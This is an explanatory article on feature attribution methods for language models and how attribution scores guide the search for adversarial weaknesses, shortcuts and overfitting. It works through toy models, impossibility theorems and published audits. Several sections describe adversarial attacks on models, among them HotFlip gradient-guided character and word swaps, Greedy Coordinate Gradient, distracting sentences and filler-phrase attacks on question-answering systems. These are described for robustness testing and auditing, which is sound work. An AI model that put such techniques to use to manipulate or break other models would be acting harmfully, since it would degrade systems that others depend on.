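# Using feature attributions to find adversarial weaknesses and overfitting in language models

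## What feature attribution, adversarial examples and overfitting are

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its influence on a model's output. For a language model, the parts are words or fragments of words, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights over the text. Some authors call the scores saliency or salience. People use them to justify a prediction to the person it concerns, and to debug models. If a word that should not matter has a large score, the model may be easy to fool, or may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

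*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an early case. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of the posts held back from training right, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have trusted it. But an attribution for one post put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

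### From text to a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The model's layers turn the embeddings into one or more raw output scores called logits. In a classifier with two labels, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit z into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and larger logits give probabilities closer to 1.

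A model that writes text computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, uses these logits to pick the next token, and repeats. Most attribution methods were developed for classifiers. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that they cannot simply be extended to text generators, because each new token depends on the model's own earlier output as well as the prompt.

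The gradient measures how fast the output logit would change if one number in one input embedding changed by a tiny amount. One forward pass through the model's layers and one backward pass give the gradient for every number in every embedding.

### A model small enough to score by hand

Suppose a sentiment model judges film reviews by four words, each counting 1 if present and 0 if absent:

logit = −2 + 2(excellent) + 0.5(plot) − 1(bad) + 3(Friday)

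No other word affects the logit, and the model classifies a review as positive when the logit is above zero. A review with "excellent", "plot" and "Friday" has a logit of 3.5, which corresponds to a 0.97 probability of being positive. An empty review has a logit of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12.

Attribution divides the difference between those two outputs among the input features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is an uninformative input, here the empty review. The attributions are 2 for "excellent", 0.5 for "plot" and 3 for "Friday". They add up to 5.5, the difference between −2 and 3.5. This adding-up property is called completeness.

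"Friday" has the highest score of the three, though the day of the week has nothing to do with whether a film is good. The word is an innocuous feature, meaning a part of the input that should not change the right answer, such as a filler phrase, a name or a punctuation mark.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and deletion

In a real model each token is an embedding with many coordinates, so a method has to boil many slopes down to one score. Write eᵢ for the embedding of token i and f for the output. Two common recipes, both of which Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested on text classifiers, are:

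gradient norm: ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖

gradient times input: eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

The norm measures the overall size of the slopes, as the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). It has no sign, so a high score may mark evidence for or against the prediction. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching coordinate of the embedding and adds the products, so its score can be positive or negative.

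Both recipes fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns no influence to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

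IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input network, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output. Completeness holds in general because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the slopes along a path gives the difference between the outputs at its ends. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates.

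In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000 points. With a single step and an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients reduces to gradient times input.

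The attributions that integrated gradients produces depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Neither answer is wrong, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

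For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They concede that these don't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a completely unimportant word. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied systems that answer questions about images, tables and passages. Their baseline was an empty question with the image, table or passage left unchanged.

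Deletion needs no calculus. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word i as

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where f(y | x) is the probability of the label y that the model predicts for the full text. A positive score means that confidence falls when the word goes. Scores can also be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, who measured the change for the correct label, looked for words whose removal improved a sentiment model's prediction. One was "skip" in the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

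For the four-word model, gradient times input, integrated gradients and deletion all return the same scores, 2, 0.5 and 3, as long as the output is the logit. They part ways once the output is the probability, because the sigmoid bends:

| | Logit, all three methods | Probability: gradient times input | Probability: integrated gradients | Probability: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 2 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
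| plot | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Friday | 3 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Sum of scores | 5.5 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Actual change from baseline | 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At a probability of 0.97 the sigmoid is nearly flat, so gradient times input accounts for less than a fifth of the change. Deletion also underestimates the change, because the other two words keep the probability high when one is removed.

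The ranking of the words is the same in every column, but it may not be for larger models. Bastings and colleagues give an example from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a film-review sentence, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient norm, the lowest by gradient times input, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

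Because of disagreements like these, researchers ask about faithfulness, which is how well attribution scores reflect what the model uses rather than what looks plausible to a person. For example, a highlight on "excellent" would look right to a reader even if the model had ignored the word.

Attribution methods can also score parts of the model instead of parts of the text. An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers treat as one unit of analysis. Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, a variant of integrated gradients that scores single neurons.

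### LIME

LIME, the method behind the newsgroup example, fits a simple linear model to the outputs the large model gives when random words are removed from a text. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure for one text as follows.

1. List the words in the text, and represent any partial copy of it as a row of ones and zeros, 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is missing.
2. Make N partial copies. For each, choose at random how many words to keep and which ones.
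3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance between the two texts and σ is a width that the user sets (it has nothing to do with the sigmoid).
5. Select the K most useful words with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model on those words, minimising the weighted squared gap between its output and the recorded ones.

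The coefficients of the fitted model are the attribution scores. LIME would recover 2, 0.5 and 3 from the logit of the four-word model, given enough copies and a K of at least 3, because that logit is already linear.

A deep network is not linear, so Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for local fidelity, meaning that the fitted model should match the network on texts close to the one in question. If the network is strongly nonlinear even within that neighbourhood, no linear model will match it, but the user can at least see from the size of the remaining error that the fit is poor. In step 2, software can either delete a missing word or replace it with a placeholder token, and Bastings and colleagues found that this choice affected the results.

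### What the methods need and what they cost

| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs of the model for a text of n words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Gradients | One forwards and one backwards |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients, and a baseline | One forwards and one backwards per step |
| Deletion of one word | Output probabilities | One for the full text and n for the shortened ones |
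| LIME | Outputs, even bare labels | One per partial copy |

Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. Developers have this access, but outsiders studying a proprietary model do not, though they can still use deletion and LIME.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports how long several attribution methods took on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On one graphics card, gradient norm and gradient times input each took 0.63 seconds per review, while integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds. Value zeroing, a method similar to deletion that blanks out token representations inside the model, took 45.2 seconds.

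Feng and colleagues approximated deletion with gradient times input, which takes less compute, and report that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. LIME's running time depends on the model and on the number of copies, N. With 5,000 copies, explaining a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) took Ribeiro and colleagues under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining a large image-recognition network took about 10 minutes. Bastings and colleagues found that increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 improved the scores, but increasing it further to 3,000 added little.

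### Adversarial examples and the two forms of brittleness

An adversarial example is an input constructed or altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. The idea comes from image recognition, where changing the pixels too slightly for the eye to notice can change the label the model assigns. In text, any change is visible, and changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning and so change the right answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, therefore require an altered example to be valid, meaning that a human would still judge the stated answer correct.

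"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" tested models that answer questions about a paragraph by adding a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one model correctly answered John Elway. It changed its answer to Jeff Dean after the researchers added a sentence saying that a Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

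Across sixteen models the average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs. With one added sentence picked at random they scored 89.2, so the distractors did little to mislead them. (The models faced a harder version, in which the attack chose the most damaging of several sentences. People scored 79.5 on that one, and Jia and Liang put much of the drop down to unrelated slips.)

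Brittleness is a tendency to fail when an input changes in ways that should not matter, or to ignore changes that should. Each half of the definition has its own name:

- Oversensitivity is changing the output when an innocuous feature changes.
- Overstability is keeping the same output when a meaningful part of the input changes.

Jia and Liang, who drew this contrast, classed their own attack as exploiting overstability. The label can be confusing because the attack does change the model's answer. They chose it because the added sentence resembles the question, and the models treated it as an answer even though its names and numbers differed from those in the question. Someone who looks only at the output would call the same failure oversensitivity to an irrelevant sentence. Each term describes how a model responds to a particular change, and one model can easily show both.

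The four-word model gives a review containing "plot" and "bad" a logit of −2.5 and a probability of 0.08, so the verdict is negative. Adding "Friday" raises the logit to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, which makes the verdict positive. The day the reviewer saw the film should not affect the verdict, so the new review is an adversarial example. A high score on an innocuous word, such as the 3 on "Friday", predicts oversensitivity, which means that adding, removing or replacing the word may change the output when it should not.

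The other suspicious pattern is a low score on a meaningful word, which predicts overstability. "Bad" scores only −1, a third the size of the score for "Friday". Replacing "excellent" with "bad" in the glowing review with "excellent", "plot" and "Friday" lowers the logit from 3.5 to 0.5, but the model still classifies the review as positive. Using "dreadful" instead, which the model does not count, gives a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so the model rates a review with "dreadful" as more positive than one with "bad".

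Mudrakarta and colleagues used these two patterns to design their attacks on question-answering systems. They looked for questions in which generic words such as "a" and "the" had high attributions or content words had low ones. For the four-word model, the predictions are certain because a word has the same weight in every review. In a deep network, a score applies to one word in one text, so whether the word has the same influence elsewhere needs to be tested.

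### Overfitting and shortcuts

A high score on "Friday" may be a sign of overfitting or of a shortcut. Overfitting means learning a rule from accidents of the training sample, and such a rule fails even on new data from the same source. A shortcut is a rule based on a spurious correlation that runs through the whole source, so it works on the training data and often on a matching test set, but fails when the data change.

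*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass, using the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear in the other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. An overfitted rule would have failed even on new pictures with the original arrangement, while the intended rule, classifying by shape, would have passed both tests.

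Shortcuts in text often involve single words. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These models tend to predict a contradiction whenever a negation such as "never" or "no" appears. Du and colleagues cite a drop of more than 20% in BERT's accuracy when the test data don't match the training data.

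The weight on "Friday" could have either origin. Perhaps the training sample was small and a handful of Friday reviews happened to be favourable. That would be overfitting, and the rule would fail on fresh reviews from the same website. Or perhaps the website publishes its readers' favourites on Fridays. Fresh reviews from the site would then show the same pattern, accuracy on them would stay high, and the rule would fail only on reviews from elsewhere. The attribution is 3 in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as statistical tests of the association between the word and the label in the data.

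*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. It separates core features, which the task depends on, from noise features and shortcut features, and observes that a feature is a shortcut only in comparison with the other features available. For example, colour is a shortcut for recognising handwritten digits only because the digit's shape is also available to learn.

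Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inserting a shortcut into the training data themselves (a "planted shortcut"), so that they know what the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues, for instance, added made-up tokens to film reviews and made the label depend on them. A faithful attribution method should then rank those tokens highest.

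## Theory: what a word's influence implies about a model's weakness

An attacker who wants to change a model's output needs to know which word to replace and what to replace it with. The gradient gives a quick estimate of both. Several attribution scores are computed from the same gradient, so a word's score is mathematically related to its usefulness in an attack. But for most models, this relation is reliable only for very small changes.

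### How the gradient ranks word swaps

Let f be the model's output, e the embedding of the token at one position, and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight line around the current input, and gives

f(text with e′) − f(text with e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂f/∂e

The formula multiplies the distance moved along each coordinate of the embedding by the slope for that coordinate, then adds up the products. One backward pass gives the slopes at every position, and the model's embedding table contains every possible e′. The attacker can therefore rank all the swaps without running the model again. Measuring the effects exactly would take about a million runs for a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

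Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built an attack on this estimate, mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. They aimed to raise the loss J, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong about the true label. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector x, a list with a 1 in the place for that character and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character a for character b moves the 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

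∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

This is the same estimate in different notation, because multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one embedding. The attack combines several swaps by recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the most promising partial results. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

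Gradient times input is a special case of the formula in which the replacement is the all-zero embedding, so the estimated change is −e · ∂f/∂e. The score therefore estimates how far the output would fall if the word's embedding became zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same formula with reward models, which score the quality of a written answer. One backward pass estimates every token's contribution, whereas exact substitution would take one run per token.

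By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated change is at most the L2 norm of the gradient times the distance between the two embeddings. If the norm is large at a position, some change to the embedding there would move the output a lot, although there may be no real token in that direction.

### Why the estimate can fail for text

A Taylor expansion is most accurate close to its starting point. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but can only replace a token with another token, whose embedding is some distance away.

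In the four-word model, a review with "plot" and "bad" has a logit of −2.5 and a 0.08 probability of being positive. Replacing "bad" with "Friday" raises the logit by 3 − (−1) = 4, an estimate that is exact because the logit is linear. The slope of the probability at the original review is only 0.07 per unit of logit, so the estimated rise in probability is 4 × 0.07 = 0.28, which would leave the probability at 0.36 and the verdict negative. The actual probability after the swap is 0.82, so a tester who relied on the probability estimate would have dismissed a swap that reverses the verdict.

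In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed the effect of distance while searching ten open language models for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary items that a model fails to repeat when asked. Their search used a first-order estimate of how uncertain each token would make the model, and by default considered only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. When they widened the neighbourhood, the number of glitch tokens among the first 1,000 candidates generally fell, which they attributed to the estimate becoming less accurate with distance.

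Another remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist swaps. *ADAPT* (2026) describes how Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used attack on language models, picks candidate swaps by gradient, runs the model on each one and keeps the best. Errors in the gradient can then make the attacker miss a good swap, but not mistake a failed swap for a success.

Even an accurate estimate would not identify a weakness by itself, because the gradient ranks swaps by their effect on the output, whether or not the right answer has changed. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review, for example, should change the model's classification. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words, they did not replace common function words, and they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under these constraints they could create only 41 adversarial examples, from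 2% of the correctly classified test reviews. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" in a scathing review made the model misclassify it.

### Two redundant words

The gradient can also miss a weakness completely. Suppose a model's output is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if a review contains "Friday" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "weekend". An output of 1 means a positive verdict and 0 a negative one. Either word is enough for a positive verdict, although neither says anything about the film.

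When a review contains both "Friday" and "weekend", the sum is 2, which is past the point where the output levels off at 1, so the gradient for each word is 0. Deleting either word leaves the other, and the output is still 1, so both deletion scores are also 0.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline with neither word and raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. At a fraction α along the way, the output is min(1, 2α). The slope for each word is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. The slope averages ½, so each word gets a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1.

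LIME gives each word a score of 0.5 if it weights the four possible copies of the text equally (both words, only the first, only the second, or neither). The scores move towards 0 as the copy with neither word gets less weight.

A tester might use the scores to predict what will happen when someone edits a review:

| Edit | Change predicted from gradient or deletion scores | Change predicted from integrated gradients | Actual change |
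|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one of the two words | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Delete both | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Insert one word where there was neither | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Insert the second word where there was one | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

With the gradient or deletion scores, the tester would dismiss both words and miss an easy attack, adding "Friday" to any negative review. Integrated gradients would give the tester reason to suspect both words. But if the tester then checked by deleting only one, the model's output wouldn't change, and the suspicion would seem unfounded. The tester can expose the fault by inserting one of the words into a review that has neither, or by deleting both together.

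Integrated gradients can also give a score of zero to a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the path from the baseline, so it gets the entire score of 1 and the second gets 0, even though setting the second input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

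A text often expresses the same thing in several ways. If two words nearly always occur together in the training data, training does little to determine which one a model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here means that the ranking leaves no pair undecided, not that scores add up.) The proof relies on the fact that different models can fit the same data about equally well while ranking the features differently.

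### The impossibility theorems

Completeness helped integrated gradients in the redundant-words example because the scores had to add up to the whole change in output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness does not make a method reliable in general.

Reading an attribution can be treated as a hypothesis test. A tester sees the scores for one input and must choose between two hypotheses about what happens when one feature changes by up to δ and the others stay fixed. For a suspected spurious feature, the first hypothesis could be that the output doesn't change, and the second that it changes by at least ε. Specificity is the probability that the tester chooses the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the tester chooses the second when it is true. Each is measured on the model that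 makes it lowest.

A tester who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. One who always picks the second hypothesis has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. In every case of pure guessing, the two add up to 1. The main theorem says that no way of reading the scores does better than this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, deletion or LIME.

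It also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the tester is asking about. The second is that the set of models under consideration is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

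A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between:

| Model | Score | Effect of a small increase at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point, then stays level | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 and beyond | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 by the halfway point, then falls through 1 | 1 | Output falls |
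| Rises to 1 by the halfway point, then falls through 0 | 0 | Output falls |

A score of 1 can occur with any of the three local behaviours, and a score of 0 can occur even when the slope is steep. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any local behaviour, some model produces both. The plain gradient would distinguish the three behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it is reliable for small enough changes, but this guarantee doesn't extend to larger ones.

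These are worst-case results, so models trained in practice may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. In a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with random a, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, though none on language. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the tests, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

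The proof also doesn't cover every way of representing text. It assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Embeddings are continuous, but a feature that only records whether a word is present has two values.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. Whether it does depends on what the tester already knows about the model. Gradients are uninformative if the tester knows only that the model is differentiable, because someone could alter the model in a tiny region around one input to produce any gradient there without changing its predictions on any finite set of other inputs. Gradients become informative if the tester also knows that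 the gradient is bounded and can change only at a limited rate. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when their depth is limited.

Günther and colleagues prove that where a single explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations is too. This counts against treating a pattern of scores over many texts as proof about other texts. Their theorems concern tabular data, and they leave language models for later work. They still regard explanations as a useful heuristic for debugging.

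### Testing the model directly

The impossibility theorem restricts what a tester can conclude from scores alone. A tester who can run the model is free to change the feature and look. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this: pick n values of the feature at random within the range of interest, run the model on each, and declare it sensitive if the output ever moves by more than ε. A model that ignores the feature never triggers the alarm, so specificity is 1. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the feature, then

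sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracketed term is 0.6, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

For a single word in a text, the tester can try every replacement on a list. But text generators usually pick tokens at random from the likely ones, so their output varies even when the input doesn't. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) accounts for this by sampling several answers to the original text and several to a version with one token replaced by a near neighbour. A token counts as influential only if the answers differ more between the two versions than among repeated runs of the original. The method needs no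 access to the model's internals.

### High scores on useful features

Even when a large score correctly shows that a model uses a feature unrelated to the right answer, the model may not be overfitting. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give non-zero scores to suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical association with the label, but it helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature.

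Suppose a model judges reviews by counting favourable words. Long reviews contain more of these words whatever the verdict, so the raw count is a noisy guide. A good model might therefore subtract something for length, even if length is unrelated to the verdict, and an attribution method would then give length a negative score. This correction is sensible and would still work on new data from the same source, but an attacker could exploit it by padding a favourable review with neutral filler until the model classified it as negative. The negative score would correctly indicate that the model is oversensitive to length, but it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of overfitting.

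### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. It tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has a similar problem. It collects cases in which attribution and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The best-known case for attribution comes from image recognition, where the highlighted parts of an image can look just as sensible after researchers randomise the network's weights. An edge detector, which involves no learning, produces similar pictures.

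The paper's own experiments use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's internal activity. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes for sentiment did far better than random guessing on every layer of BERT. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers still pass on some information about which words a text contains, and a probe can use it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting internal features.

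*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis. Attribution findings could be tested this way too.

1. Choose a measure of success, such as the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs.
2. Compute it for the trained model.
3. Build B alternative models that lack the suspected mechanism, for example by randomising the weights, and compute the same measure for each.
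4. Count the alternatives that do at least as well as the trained model, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

The result is a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well if the alternative hypothesis were true. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained model, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three match it, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the finding is weak. Comparing the model with random networks tests whether the result depends on training at all, while comparing it with a partly trained copy tests whether the result depends on the later stages of training. Neither comparison would show that a highlighted word is a weakness.

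Several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence, a harder problem that the paper raises and statistical tests do not solve. Its example moves the redundant-words model inside a network. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. On ordinary inputs, "the network uses A", "the network uses B" and "the network uses both" all predict the output perfectly. To decide between them, one can set only A to 1 while the input is 0, then only B. The output becomes 1 both times, which only the third explanation predicts. The interventions to try are obvious in this small example, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

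The paper does not apply these demands to exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Attribution counts as exploratory work if the tester treats a suspicious score as a hypothesis.

### From a score to a test

If "Friday" has a high attribution score in a favourable review, it may also push the model towards a positive verdict in other reviews. A tester can check this hypothesis by inserting "Friday" into negative reviews, removing it from positive ones, and replacing it with "Tuesday". If the verdicts change, the model is oversensitive to the word on those reviews, even if the attribution method has theoretical defects. If removing the word changes nothing, another word may have the same effect, so the tester should also try inserting and removing pairs of words before dropping the hypothesis.

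We cannot tell from the theory how often such a hypothesis will be right. Finding out requires experiments with planted shortcuts and studies of how often people see faults that aren't there.

A word's low score is a reason to test other words first, but it does not show that the model is safe. A word that an attacker might add has no score until it is in the text. Ruling out redundant words by testing takes many runs of the model, because a 20-word review has 190 pairs of words and more than a million possible combinations to delete. To establish that no edit of a certain size changes the prediction, the tester has to search all edits of that size or prove a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

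## Audits of trained models: from suspicious words to failing questions

An audit applies this reasoning to a model that someone has already trained. Mudrakarta and colleagues set the pattern in 2018 with three question-answering systems, one each for images, tables and passages of text. They left the systems' parameters alone and changed only the inputs. Their workflow had five steps:

1. Run integrated gradients on many questions, with an empty question as the baseline, and score every word.
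2. Count how often each word has the top score in its question.
3. Delete every word from the questions except the few that most often come top, and measure how much accuracy remains. This is the reduced-vocabulary test.
4. Write attacks. Generic words with high scores go into filler phrases, and words with low scores replace meaningful ones.
5. Repeat the filler attack with phrases made of low-scoring words, as a control.

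For the image system, they left out questions that got the same answer with all their words removed, because there was then no change of answer for the scores to explain.

### Questions about images

The image system chose its answers from the 3,000 most common ones in its training data. It got 61.1% of the validation questions right, compared with 66.7% for the best system at the time. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. The system still answered "very" when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

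Across the dataset, the words that most often had the highest attribution were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The system kept more than half of its original accuracy when every word except "color" was deleted from every question. But it kept 44.3% of that accuracy with no question at all, by guessing from the image, so "color" accounted for only a small part of what remained. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the system used generic words to determine the type of answer and then used the image to choose the answer itself.

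They tested for overstability by replacing the subject of each question with one of ten nouns that consistently had low scores, such as "childhood", "copyrights" and "tweet". On average, 75.6% of the questions that the system had answered correctly got the same answer as before. Many of the new questions made no sense, but the system had to pick one of its 3,000 answers.

The test for oversensitivity put a filler phrase in front of every question:

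| Phrase added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| All three attacks pooled | 19% |
| Control: "tell me" | 51.3% |
| Control: "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Control: "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| All three controls pooled | 46.9% |

In the pooled rows, a question counts as right only if the system answers it correctly with each of the three phrases. The fairest single comparison is between the two four-word phrases. "In not many words" lowered accuracy by 28.6 percentage points, and "answer this for me" lowered it by 11.3.

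### Questions about tables

The second system, Neural Programmer, answered questions about Wikipedia tables by writing a short program whose steps each selected an operation and a column. Its accuracy was 33.5%. The researchers attributed its choice of each operation, rather than its final answer, to the words of the question.

For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", the system's program included the operation "first", which takes the first row of the table, and the word "gold" had a high attribution score for that choice. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. When Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the system on tables with reordered rows, its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

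In the reduced-vocabulary test, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy with a vocabulary of only five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker that the system adds when the question matches something in the table. It also had separate hints about which columns matched the question, so it still received some information from the deleted words.

The filler phrases for this system used words with high scores for unrelated operations. For example, "not" was a trigger for the operations "next", "last" and "min".

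| Phrase | Accuracy with the phrase before the question | Accuracy with the phrase after it |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Control: "please answer" | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| Control: "do you know" | 31.2% | 29.5% |

Pooled, the attacks cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, and the controls cut it to 27.1%.

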